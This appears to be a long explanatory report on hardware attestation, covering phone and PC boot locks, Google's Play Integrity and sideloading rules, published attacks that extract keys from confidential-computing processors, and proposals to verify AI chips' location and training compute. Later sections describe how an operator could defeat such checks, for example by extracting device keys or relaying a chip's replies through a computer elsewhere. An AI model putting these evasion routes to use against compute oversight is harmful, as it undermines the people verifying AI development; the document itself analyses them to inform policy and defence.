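### Why the rules outlasted the keys

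Contracts gave the licensing authority control over the products in the shops. A manufacturer that seriously breaks HDCP's technical rules owes between $1 million and $8 million in damages, and film companies can go to court themselves to stop its sales. The programme of a Chaos Computer Club congress described makers who add features without approval as living in "constant fear that their device keys would be revoked". The authority therefore had to discipline only a few hundred companies, which built the equipment that nearly everyone used. A leaked key did not help a family whose television and player still followed the old rules.

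People determined to copy films could usually do so, partly because one person who unlocked a film could give it to millions of others, who then didn't have to unlock it themselves. The same kind of key might work much better where every machine has to be unlocked separately. It is also hard to say how much owners complied because of contracts or law, and how much because most of them only wanted to watch the film and had no reason to resist.

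The studios could reply that they only ever needed locks to keep casual copying inconvenient. In 2007, Michael Ayers, the chairman of AACS LA, expected further attacks and planned to answer them with new keys. Solveig Singleton of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank, argued that Apple could not have persuaded music companies to supply its online shop without some reasonable assurance that the songs would not turn up free everywhere else. Emery Simon of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that without copy protection his television would be as useless as a car without gasoline. Customers also benefit from being able to rent a film for much less than its purchase price, which is hard to offer if every renter can keep a perfect copy.

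Felten replied to Singleton that every song Apple sold was already available free on file-sharing networks, and that Apple let customers burn songs to unprotected CDs. This weakens the claim that the locks kept songs scarce. But Singleton's argument was about what the music companies would agree to, and Felten's reply doesn't show that they would have signed without the locks. The rental argument seems stronger at first, but it only justifies locks on rented films, and the owners who lost Ultra HD playback had bought their discs.

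## What can makers of phones and PCs do to owners?

The makers of phones and PCs hold keys that control which operating system a machine will start, which gives them more power than a film company has over a disc player. This power can harm an owner in three ways. She may be unable to change the software. She may be able to change it, but then find that her bank's app no longer works. Or the company may stop signing software for her machine, leaving her with a working device that gets no more fixes.

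### Who can replace the operating system

The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system. A locked bootloader enforces verified boot, so it starts only a system signed with an approved key. This protects the owner against a thief, who might otherwise load an altered system to get around the screen lock. It can also prevent owners from running a system of their choice if they can't approve a key themselves.

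Only Apple can unlock an iPhone's bootloader. The phone has no setting for it, so an owner who wants a different operating system has to find a security flaw, and Apple closes such flaws in its updates. The American copyright exemption for installing unapproved software on phones does not require Apple to make this possible.

Google's Pixel phones let an owner unlock the bootloader, which erases her data so that a thief cannot unlock the phone to read it. She can then install another system, such as GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, and lock the bootloader again with that system's key. According to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, the secure hardware then reports the phone's state as "SelfSigned" instead of "Verified", along with a fingerprint of the key. The owner keeps the protection of verified boot under a key that she chose. Many other Android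 phones do not permit unlocking.

On a PC, Secure Boot keeps a list of accepted signers and a list of revoked ones, and a further set of keys controls changes to both. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that all Windows devices with Secure Boot have carried the same Microsoft certificates. On most PCs, the owner can turn Secure Boot off or enrol other keys in the firmware settings, but few people do. The large Linux distributions have Microsoft sign a small program that starts the operating system, so that owners can run it without changing those settings.

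| | iPhone | Pixel phone | Most Windows PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose key does the device accept when new? | Apple's | Google's | Microsoft's, and often the PC maker's |
| Can the owner approve another key? | No | Yes, after erasing the phone | Usually |
| Can the owner turn the check off? | No | Yes | Usually |

None of these arrangements includes owner override. An owner who enrols her own key decides what software runs, but the TPM or the phone's secure hardware still reports her choice accurately to anyone she allows to check.

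### Which apps Android will install

Most owners keep the operating system that came with the phone and only want to choose their apps. Android has long let them install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). On 30 September 2026, Google began to require that apps come from developers who have verified their identity with Google and registered the app. The rule first applied to seven app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google will extend it to other countries from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps, including open-source collections.

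Google says it needs the rule because scammers whose apps it removes come back under new names. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the rule to an ID check at an airport, which confirms who a traveller is without searching the bags. A full account costs $25. Students and hobbyists can avoid the fee and the government ID, but can then share their apps with only 50 devices. Google says malware is 90 times more common from sideloaded sources than on its own store, according to *Android developer verification*, daily.dev's summary of a Google post. That figure is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't show how many criminals an identity check would stop, since they could pay someone else to register.

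Google has built a way around the rule, so Keep Android Open, a campaign against it, is wrong to say that Google will "irrevocably" block people from running the software they choose. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The owner turns on a setting, confirms that nobody is pressuring her, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. She can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. The wait is sensible because a scammer on the phone will struggle to keep a victim under pressure for a whole day. Owners who install apps from a computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait.

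The campaign has a stronger argument when it complains that people bought their phones on other terms. The rule applies to phones running Android 7, released in 2016, or later. A company that controls a phone's system software can therefore add conditions years after the sale. Google says registered apps already make up over 99% of installations, so few owners will notice. In *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, Keverenge (2026) reported a poll by the website Android Authority in which 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open, but readers of such a site care more about sideloading than most people do.

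The rule covers only certified devices, which have passed Google's compatibility tests and shipped with Google's anti-malware software. A phone running GrapheneOS is not certified, so the rule does not apply to it, but many apps now block uncertified phones.

### How Play Integrity judges a phone

These apps use Play Integrity, a Google service that lets an app's developer check whether a phone is genuine. When a customer wants to transfer money, for example, her bank's app requests a verdict through the Google software on her phone. The phone's secure hardware signs a statement that includes whether the bootloader is locked and which key verified the operating system. Google's servers evaluate this evidence and return a verdict, and the bank's server decides whether to allow the transfer.

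Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* sets out what each verdict has required since May 2025:

- Basic integrity means that the request came from a physical Android device. The bootloader may be unlocked.
- Device integrity means that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified image from the phone's manufacturer.
- Strong integrity also requires a security update within the last year.

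GrapheneOS on a locked Pixel fails the check for device integrity because, although the bootloader is locked, the operating system isn't certified. Developers have to opt in to receive the basic and strong verdicts. A bank that uses the default settings learns only whether the phone has device integrity, so it can't tell a locked phone running GrapheneOS from a simulated phone on a fraudster's server.

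A certified phone can pass the device integrity check even if it hasn't had a security update for years. When Google made security updates a requirement for strong integrity, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. A bank that insisted on strong integrity would turn away many customers with ordinary phones, so it has a commercial reason to accept the weaker verdict. If it does, it admits badly outdated phones and rejects fully updated ones running GrapheneOS.

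Google says that Play Integrity "does not block access to any functionality itself" because developers decide how to use its verdicts. In 2026, GrapheneOS users found that they could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) quotes Volkswagen's support staff, who said the app relied on "certified Android standards". Google and the developer can therefore each tell an excluded owner that the other is responsible.

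### Why a bank would want the check

Fraudsters run altered copies of apps, or simulate thousands of phones on a server to open fake accounts. Malware with full control of a phone can read what its owner types into a banking app. Cheats modify games to see through walls. In each case, the company's server is exchanging data with software that the company did not write and can't recognise without attestation. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* says that apps using its integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps.

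This figure is hard to interpret because companies that adopt the checks probably take other precautions too, and unauthorised use may include people who merely got a paid app for free. The figure also doesn't separate alternative operating systems from simulated phones and tampered apps, so it can't show how much fraud a bank prevents by excluding GrapheneOS.

Small developers want attestation too, since a one-man business may have no fraud department. Apple's equivalent service, App Attest, is coming to Macs with macOS 27. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a developer who welcomed it because he could now offer AI and sharing features with less worry that strangers would abuse his servers.

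Theft is a good reason for a locked bootloader but a weaker one for certification. A phone locked with GrapheneOS's key also won't start a system that a thief has altered. Binding a login to a key inside the phone stops a criminal from copying the login to another device, whichever system the owner has installed.

Determined attackers can also get past the check. BMI's *MDVM Concept*, a design document for the German government's digital identity wallet, says that well-documented methods use leaked device keys to make a modified phone look like a locked one. Some of these keys stayed usable because Google had not yet revoked them. The check therefore rejects an honest GrapheneOS user but may accept a fraudster with a leaked key. A bank can still reasonably want a check that stops most amateurs.

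Google itself suggests milder responses than a ban. A bank could ask for extra proof of identity when a phone fails the check, and a game company could put untrusted phones together on one server, so that cheats would mostly play against each other. ASN Bank in the Netherlands seems to have chosen something in between. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects user reports that the bank's app still opens on uncertified systems but has intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, since mid-October.

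### GrapheneOS's alternative

GrapheneOS asks banks to keep using attestation but to read the phone's signed statement themselves. Google confirms that any developer can do this. The statement contains the fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes its fingerprints for 21 Pixel models. A bank can add these to its approved list and also check how recent the phone's security updates are. GrapheneOS argues that developers who refuse to do this are enforcing "Google's business interests rather than security", because its system lacks only a licence for Google's apps.

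The technical part of this argument is convincing. The bank would get better evidence than a one-word verdict, and an impostor operating system couldn't produce GrapheneOS's fingerprint without its signing key or a leaked device key. Google would still certify the hardware but no longer judge the software.

To support GrapheneOS, though, the bank's staff would have to decide whether they trust it, add new models as they appear, and keep up with changes such as Google's new root key, all for a small number of customers. Schoen predicted this neglect of rare systems in 2004, and it can happen even if no one at the bank dislikes GrapheneOS.

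The consequences depend on where the owner lives. Google Wallet does not make contactless payments on GrapheneOS. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the GrapheneOS project knows of other payment apps that work in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America. North America, which has about 35% of GrapheneOS's users, has few such apps.

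In November 2026 the dispute became a competition complaint, at least informally. Simons (2026), in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*, reported the project's allegation that Google was asking phone makers whether they worked with GrapheneOS and threatening them. The project had such a partnership with Motorola. According to Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, it also expects Google to start locking the bootloaders of Pixels and wants to talk to the US Justice Department. These are one side's allegations, and the project has not said that it filed anything. But GrapheneOS does depend on permission from Google, its competitor. If Google locked future Pixels, their owners couldn't install GrapheneOS even if they were willing to give up their bank's app.

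### The attempt to bring attestation to the web

A customer whose bank rejects her phone can often still use the bank's website. In July 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have extended the same kind of check to browsers. A website could have requested a signed statement from an attester, such as Google Play, that the visitor's browser was running on a genuine device. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake ad views and cheating in games.

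Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the smaller browsers Brave and Vivaldi. Critics expected sites to turn away unapproved browsers and systems, much as Schoen had forecast twenty years earlier. They also feared that advertisers would use the check against people who block ads.

The engineers had anticipated part of this and suggested that browsers might refuse to attest for a small, random share of visits. A site that insisted on attestation would lose some ordinary visitors, so it could use the statements to measure fraud overall but not to exclude anyone. This was one of the few attempts to limit verifiers by design, but they didn't commit to it in the proposal. It would also have disappointed the site operators who most wanted to block individual bots. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would pursue a narrower version for media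 players embedded in Android apps.

In a statement that Tsai quotes, GrapheneOS points out that Apple already brought attestation to websites through a system called Privacy Pass, and says Google intends to do the same.

### Identity and age checks in Europe

People can switch banks, but not the issuer of their national identity. EU countries are introducing digital wallets, phone apps that hold official documents, and some of these depend on Google's Play Integrity service to check the app. Italy's *Wallet Solution Requirements* tells the provider to use the most secure method that the maker of the operating system offers, and names Play Integrity as an example. Waag, a Dutch research institute, says that the Dutch and Italian wallets both use Play Integrity unconditionally, while Switzerland dropped it over concerns about data protection, sovereignty and freedom of choice. Waag also calls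 Play Integrity a clear violation of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, though this is an advocate's interpretation and not a ruling.

Waag blames the EU's technical framework for recommending Google's service, but the European Commission denies that it does. A Commission official wrote in a letter of August 2026, *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, that the rules neither require nor recommend any company's integrity service. They require each wallet's provider to establish that its app is authentic, and leave the method to each member state. The Commission should know what its own framework says, but its answer does little to help an Italian who uses GrapheneOS, because Italy's government chose the method.

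Dropping Google's Play Integrity may not help such people either. Germany's earlier documents named it, whereas the current design relies on the phone's own signed statement, which is the evidence GrapheneOS wants verifiers to use. But the design lists an unknown system image, "e.g. custom ROM", among the threats this evidence should detect. If the government applies that literally, it will exclude GrapheneOS even without Play Integrity.

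The EU's age-check app, which lets people prove they are old enough for a website without giving their name, has caused a similar argument. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reports that a maintainer called hardware-bound attestation a requirement of the project. This may be less restrictive than it sounds, because a phone can keep the proof of age in protected hardware without anyone approving its whole operating system, and the specification lets whoever deploys the app decide whether to use Play Integrity. However, issuers are expected to give proofs only to apps on a list that the Commission maintains, so a modified version would need approval, as with Netrek.

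### When the signer stops signing

Two of the Microsoft certificates behind Secure Boot, both from 2011, expired in 2026. The one that authorised changes to the lists of accepted and revoked signers expired on 24 June, and the one that signed the Windows bootloader expired on 19 October. Microsoft had prepared replacements, which most PCs receive automatically.

A PC that missed the new Secure Boot certificates "will still start and operate normally", according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). But it gradually loses protection. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* explains that Microsoft can't use the expired certificate to sign new revocations, so the PC may go on accepting start-up software that Microsoft has since found to be dangerous. People still using Windows 10, which Microsoft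 stopped supporting in October 2025, have to join its Extended Security Updates programme to get the new certificates, according to Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks*.

When a company stops supporting a device, the owner's options depend heavily on her freedom to change the software. She can usually install Linux on a PC that Microsoft no longer supports and get updates from someone else, but she can't do this with an iPhone that Apple no longer supports. An unlockable Android phone falls in between, because another group can keep updating the operating system but not the firmware, which needs the manufacturer's signature. GrapheneOS publishes fingerprints only for models that still receive proper firmware and driver updates, so it too depends on the manufacturer.

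Owners can also be locked out of services without having modified their phones. The German wallet's design calls for a database of known weaknesses in each phone model and for blocking the use of identity keys on phones that are not secure enough. If researchers find a serious flaw in a phone that its maker no longer updates, the owner could lose her digital identity card on it.

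## What does a key leaked from a secure enclave allow?

A bank checks its customers' phones to protect itself, but in cloud computing the customers check the cloud company's machines. The company's administrators can ordinarily read anything in a rented virtual machine's memory. Customers can encrypt files on disk and network traffic, but a processor has to work on readable data.

Cloud companies used to address this worry with background checks and audits. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the administrators never have, and attestation lets the customer confirm that this protection is on before sending anything. The customer trusts the chip maker instead of the cloud company. The company can still switch the machine off, but it is not supposed to be able to read or secretly alter any tenant's work, even if it would want to stop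 that tenant.

### Who vouches for each system

Intel sells two such systems. SGX, which PCs once needed to play Ultra HD discs, protects part of a program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. As Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud*, Intel issues a certificate for a device key in each processor. That key certifies a second key, which signs the reports. The hospital in the earlier example used AMD's system, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), which AMD vouches for.

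Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. It encrypts the links between GPUs and the link to the main processor, which must be running a protected virtual machine. On a server with Intel processors, the customer therefore checks one report that Intel vouches for and another that Nvidia vouches for. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight GPUs. Running a well-configured model was about 1–3% slower, and training was 10–13% slower. An AI company could easily tolerate the slowdown in running models and might accept the one in training.

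### AMD's versioned device key

A chip maker needs a way to restore trust in a chip after fixing a flaw in its firmware. AMD's earlier systems had no good way to do this, because each chip had one device key that firmware updates didn't change. Even after an update, a cloud company could reinstall old firmware with a known hole, extract the key, and sign reports claiming that the machine had the latest firmware.

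SEV-SNP gives each firmware version a different secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the method, which is easiest to follow for an imaginary chip that can only ever have three firmware versions. The factory puts a root seed in the chip, and this serves as the secret for version 3, s₃. The chip calculates the other two with a hash function H:

s₂ = H(s₃)

s₁ = H(s₂)

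The chip derives its device key from a secret specific to the firmware version it has loaded. An attacker who breaks into version 1 learns its secret, s₁, and can forge reports from that version. To forge reports from version 2, he would need s₂, but computing it from s₁ would mean running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible. He therefore can't fool a customer who accepts reports only from version 2 or later.

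The reverse calculation is easy, so anyone who learns s₂ can work out s₁. AMD designed it this way so that an updated machine can still produce attestations for an older version. Real chips allow 256 versions, with a separate chain for each of three layers of updatable code. But all the secrets derive from the root seed, so anyone who learns it can calculate the secret for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't written yet.

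### Recovering the root seed by software

Shen and Qin recovered that seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They needed administrator-level control of the server and the ability to replace its stored firmware, both of which a cloud company has. They did not need to open the case. With the seed, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version, which would give the cloud company the same power to deceive the hospital that owner override does.

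The attack has two parts. The first exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, in code permanently fixed in the chip at the factory. AMD couldn't remove the flaw, so it raised the version number of its later firmware. An attacker could still go back to the old firmware, but the versioned key, as AMD designed it, would then give them only the oldest secret. The second part defeats this protection. Shen and Qin found that the chip did not properly protect the root seed from code already running on its security processor.

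AMD replied to the first part in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calling it "a legacy attack" that it had mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on newer firmware. It told Shen and Qin that the second part required no action because an attacker would have to carry out the first part beforehand.

The attack does not work on new firmware, but this reply does not address the purpose of the versioned key. The cloud company chooses which firmware its server loads, and Milan chips cannot refuse the old version. AMD created the versioned key so that customers could detect which version was loaded, but a cloud company with the root seed can hide this. However, Shen and Qin found that an extra check in later generations blocks the first part of the attack, and they demonstrated the second part only on Milan.

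### Attacks on the memory

A server's memory chips sit outside the processor, so encrypted data crosses the motherboard to reach them. Several teams have built interposers, small circuit boards that fit between the processor and the memory and let an attacker observe or interfere with this traffic.

The memory encryption on server processors is weaker than Intel's original version for PCs, which protected up to 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel switched to a simpler method, in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The processor also can't detect when the memory returns an old copy of the data.

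In September 2025 a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an interposer costing less than 50 euros that gave them access to protected memory on servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP. The university thought that maintenance staff or a government with brief access to the motherboard could use such a device without leaving a trace. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD acknowledged that the method could compromise the secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines. It planned no fix because its published threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand, did not cover this one.

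WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, followed in October. It used second-hand electronics to extract an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Intel classed the machine as fully trusted, as SecurityWeek reported, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data. Both devices worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, which for Intel meant third-generation Xeon processors.

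Later that month, largely the same group showed that newer servers with DDR5 memory were also vulnerable. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the device key that Intel certifies from a fully updated Intel machine, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on an unprotected GPU. They did this without breaking Nvidia's key, by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own and using the forged Intel report to make it believable. On AMD's newest server processors they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is serious for that program's owner but is not the same as forging AMD's reports.

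The equipment keeps getting easier to use. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a compact board that someone can install in minutes. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice, but this board runs at full speed. It makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The team used it against Intel and AMD systems, and on Intel's TDX they also forged attestation reports.

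### Is physical access out of scope?

Intel responded to TEE.fail with an announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that left its position on physical attacks unchanged. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), again ruled out a fix. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the companies were right to exclude physical access, since defending against it needs different and much more expensive measures, which the building's owner normally provides.

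A hacker who breaks into a cloud company from abroad gets an administrator's powers but can't attach a circuit board to a server. Most of the company's staff never enter the data centre. Even if confidential computing stops only people who can't physically reach the servers, it protects the hospital from nearly everyone who could otherwise read its records.

But Asad and colleagues also note that the company running the software and the company housing the hardware are usually the same, so customers trust a company to house the hardware while distrusting it to run the software. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD still released fixes for it in December 2025. Whether a company fixes such an attack may simply depend on whether it can. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated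 that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

Some recent attacks, including Shen and Qin's, also need no physical access. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a 2027 security conference, describes another, in which an administrator's software reads data from SEV-SNP virtual machines through the processor's cache.

The strongest objection to the vendors' position is that an attacker can forge a report without touching the hospital's server. He needs that server to read the hospital's records directly from memory, but to forge a report he can buy another server of the same type, extract its key at home, and use the key anywhere. Guards at the hospital's data centre can't prevent this, because an ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is.

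Rezabek and colleagues give the example of a genomics firm that promises to process its customers' data on a reputable cloud. The firm could instead run the work on a machine in its own office, and the customers would get an equally valid report. Outsiders may be able to exploit the gap too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a genuine one. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the systems affected.

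Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signed report, from a TPM that the cloud company vouches for, to show that the machine is in that company's data centre. Other services are starting to accept only individual processors they know are in secure buildings. Either measure would catch the genomics firm, but both bring back some of the trust in the cloud company that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because they think a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

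### How far one leak reaches

These attacks extracted keys or data from individual machines, using flaws that every machine of the same generation shares. None of them obtained a vendor's root key. How much an attacker can fake depends on which key he has.

| What the attacker has | What he can fake | Who can notice | Does revocation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device key of one chip | Reports of any software, in that chip's name | A verifier that knows where the chip should be, or sees it in two places at once | Yes, once someone identifies the chip |
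| A way to extract the key from any chip of one generation | The same, for every chip of that generation he can get hold of | Researchers or the vendor may find the flaw, but a verifier can't tell which chips he has attacked | Only by rejecting the whole generation, including honest owners' machines |
| The vendor's root key | Certificates for chips that don't exist, in any generation | Perhaps the vendor, if it can compare certificates in use with those it issued | Not chip by chip. Verifiers must drop the root key, and the vendor must certify every genuine chip again |

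An attacker could also compromise a generation of AMD processors by stealing the intermediate key for that processor family. He could then certify nonexistent chips as members of the family. AMD could recover by revoking the intermediate key and signing a new one with its root key, because the secrets inside the genuine chips would still be safe. That can't repair a flaw like Milan's, since an attacker could extract the seed from any chip that AMD certified again.

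A root key leak would resemble the leak of HDCP's master key, but the consequences would probably be worse. The HDCP leak did not harm families with licensed televisions, but after a root key leak, a hospital that relies on attestation could send its records to an impostor.

A single leaked device key can do wide damage if verifiers give something valuable to any machine that presents a valid report. Secret, a blockchain network that promises private transactions, gave every participating machine the same master key, protected by SGX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from the enclave on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's private data. Revoking that machine afterwards would not have made the data secret again.

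### When the operator is the adversary

Plans to govern AI chips by attestation reverse the cloud companies' usual incentives. A regulator or treaty inspector might be the verifier, checking the company or state that runs the data centre. The operator would have physical access to every server, and could gain a great deal by reporting an approved training run while carrying out a forbidden one. Concern for its reputation would do little to deter a government that had already decided to cheat.

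An inspector could make this harder by listing every processor and demanding a report from each, which would force the operator to extract a key from every server. At the 45 minutes that WireTap took, 10,000 servers would take 7,500 hours, or about a month for ten teams working around the clock. Newer servers might take more or less time. Extracting the keys would still cost little compared with the servers, though the operator would have to keep everyone on those teams from revealing the work.

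Checking the chips' location would not help the inspector much, since the chips would be where the operator had declared. The inspector would need some way to keep the operator from physically interfering with the hardware, such as an enclosure that detects tampering.

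## How would attestation govern AI chips?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in very large data centres. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider these chips a natural place to attach guarantees about AI development, because developers need many of them and few companies supply them. Chips are also easier to track than trained models, which a thief can copy, or training methods, which can spread by word of mouth. A government can count chips and visit the data centres where they run.

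Within one country, a regulator could ask cloud companies what their customers are doing. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would work between countries, because rivals may not agree on anyone they would trust to look so closely at their AI programmes. They want the chips to supply the evidence instead. Proposals range from chips that report their location to chips that stop working without permission. So far, only location reporting seems to have reached customers on a large scale.

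### Timing a chip's reply

American export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. A regulator could look for them with a landmark, a server whose position it knows. The landmark sends a chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its device key, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so

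distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km. A chip in southern China, roughly 2,000 km away, would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, and passing the message through another computer adds to the delay.

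Real networks are slower than light and rarely run in straight lines, so a chip that is where it is claimed to be may also take 13 milliseconds if the nearest landmark is far away. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect the method to show which country a chip is in but usually nothing more precise, which is enough for many export rules. They also describe a more private version, in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures the delay, and signs a statement that it is somewhere in the permitted area.

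The timing shows where the device key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who extracted the key, as researchers have done with server processors, could ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the landmark. Petrie and colleagues therefore think location checks would be much more trustworthy on chips with better physical protection for their keys.

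Researchers have become more cautious about the cost of verifying where chips are. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software alone could do this fairly cheaply, and that signal delay was harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. In September 2026, CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, found in *Tracking AI Chips* that the cost was feasible but not trivial, and warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET still preferred timed signals to alternatives such as video inspections, provided that inspectors visit in person to follow up suspicious results.

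Such visits matter because a smuggler can also keep a chip offline. The landmark then gets no answer, but the chip may instead have broken or changed hands. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after a resale. Inspectors would then at least have an address to visit when a signal went unanswered.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

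In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers show US export officials which chips they have and where. It estimates location from server-reported data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and would become compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) cites Bloomberg's assessment that the wider compliance programme was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

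The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timed signals to a landmark. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, points out that one method is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses it. The Act could therefore lead to signed location checks on every exported chip, or to occasional audits with no new technology. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so an operator could move smuggled chips out before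 the inspectors arrive.

The bill deals with reporting and would not make chips refuse work. An earlier version said it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation. This clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily or another law from requiring one, although *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, presents it as a ban.

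In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately disagreed. Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

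Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but the existence of Fleet Intelligence makes it believable. The tool's existence doesn't settle whether tracking would stop smugglers, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a 2026 news story, reports that the association also fears that rushing unproven security features into law would undermine foreign trust in American chips, an objection that applies even if tracking is feasible.

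Supporters want to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate version would include it. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations continued and the final text was due in December. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act had not yet become law.

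### Receipts for training

A chip in a permitted building can still do forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states worried about losing control of AI could agree to limit the computation used to train any one model. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

To check such a limit, each chip would attach a signed receipt to every result it passes on, recording how much arithmetic went into it. Someone could then trace the receipts back from the finished model to the random numbers that training began with, and add up the arithmetic they record. But this sum can count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 3 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C, which each add 2 units. Chip D then does 1 unit of work to combine their results. B and C each report a total of 5, so D would get 11 by adding these to its own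 1. The true total is 8, because A's 3 units should count only once. A receipt therefore has to record both the amount of work and where it came from.

The chips could merge these receipts into a single signed statement that the model took less than the agreed amount. The developer would not have to reveal the exact figure or anything about its methods.

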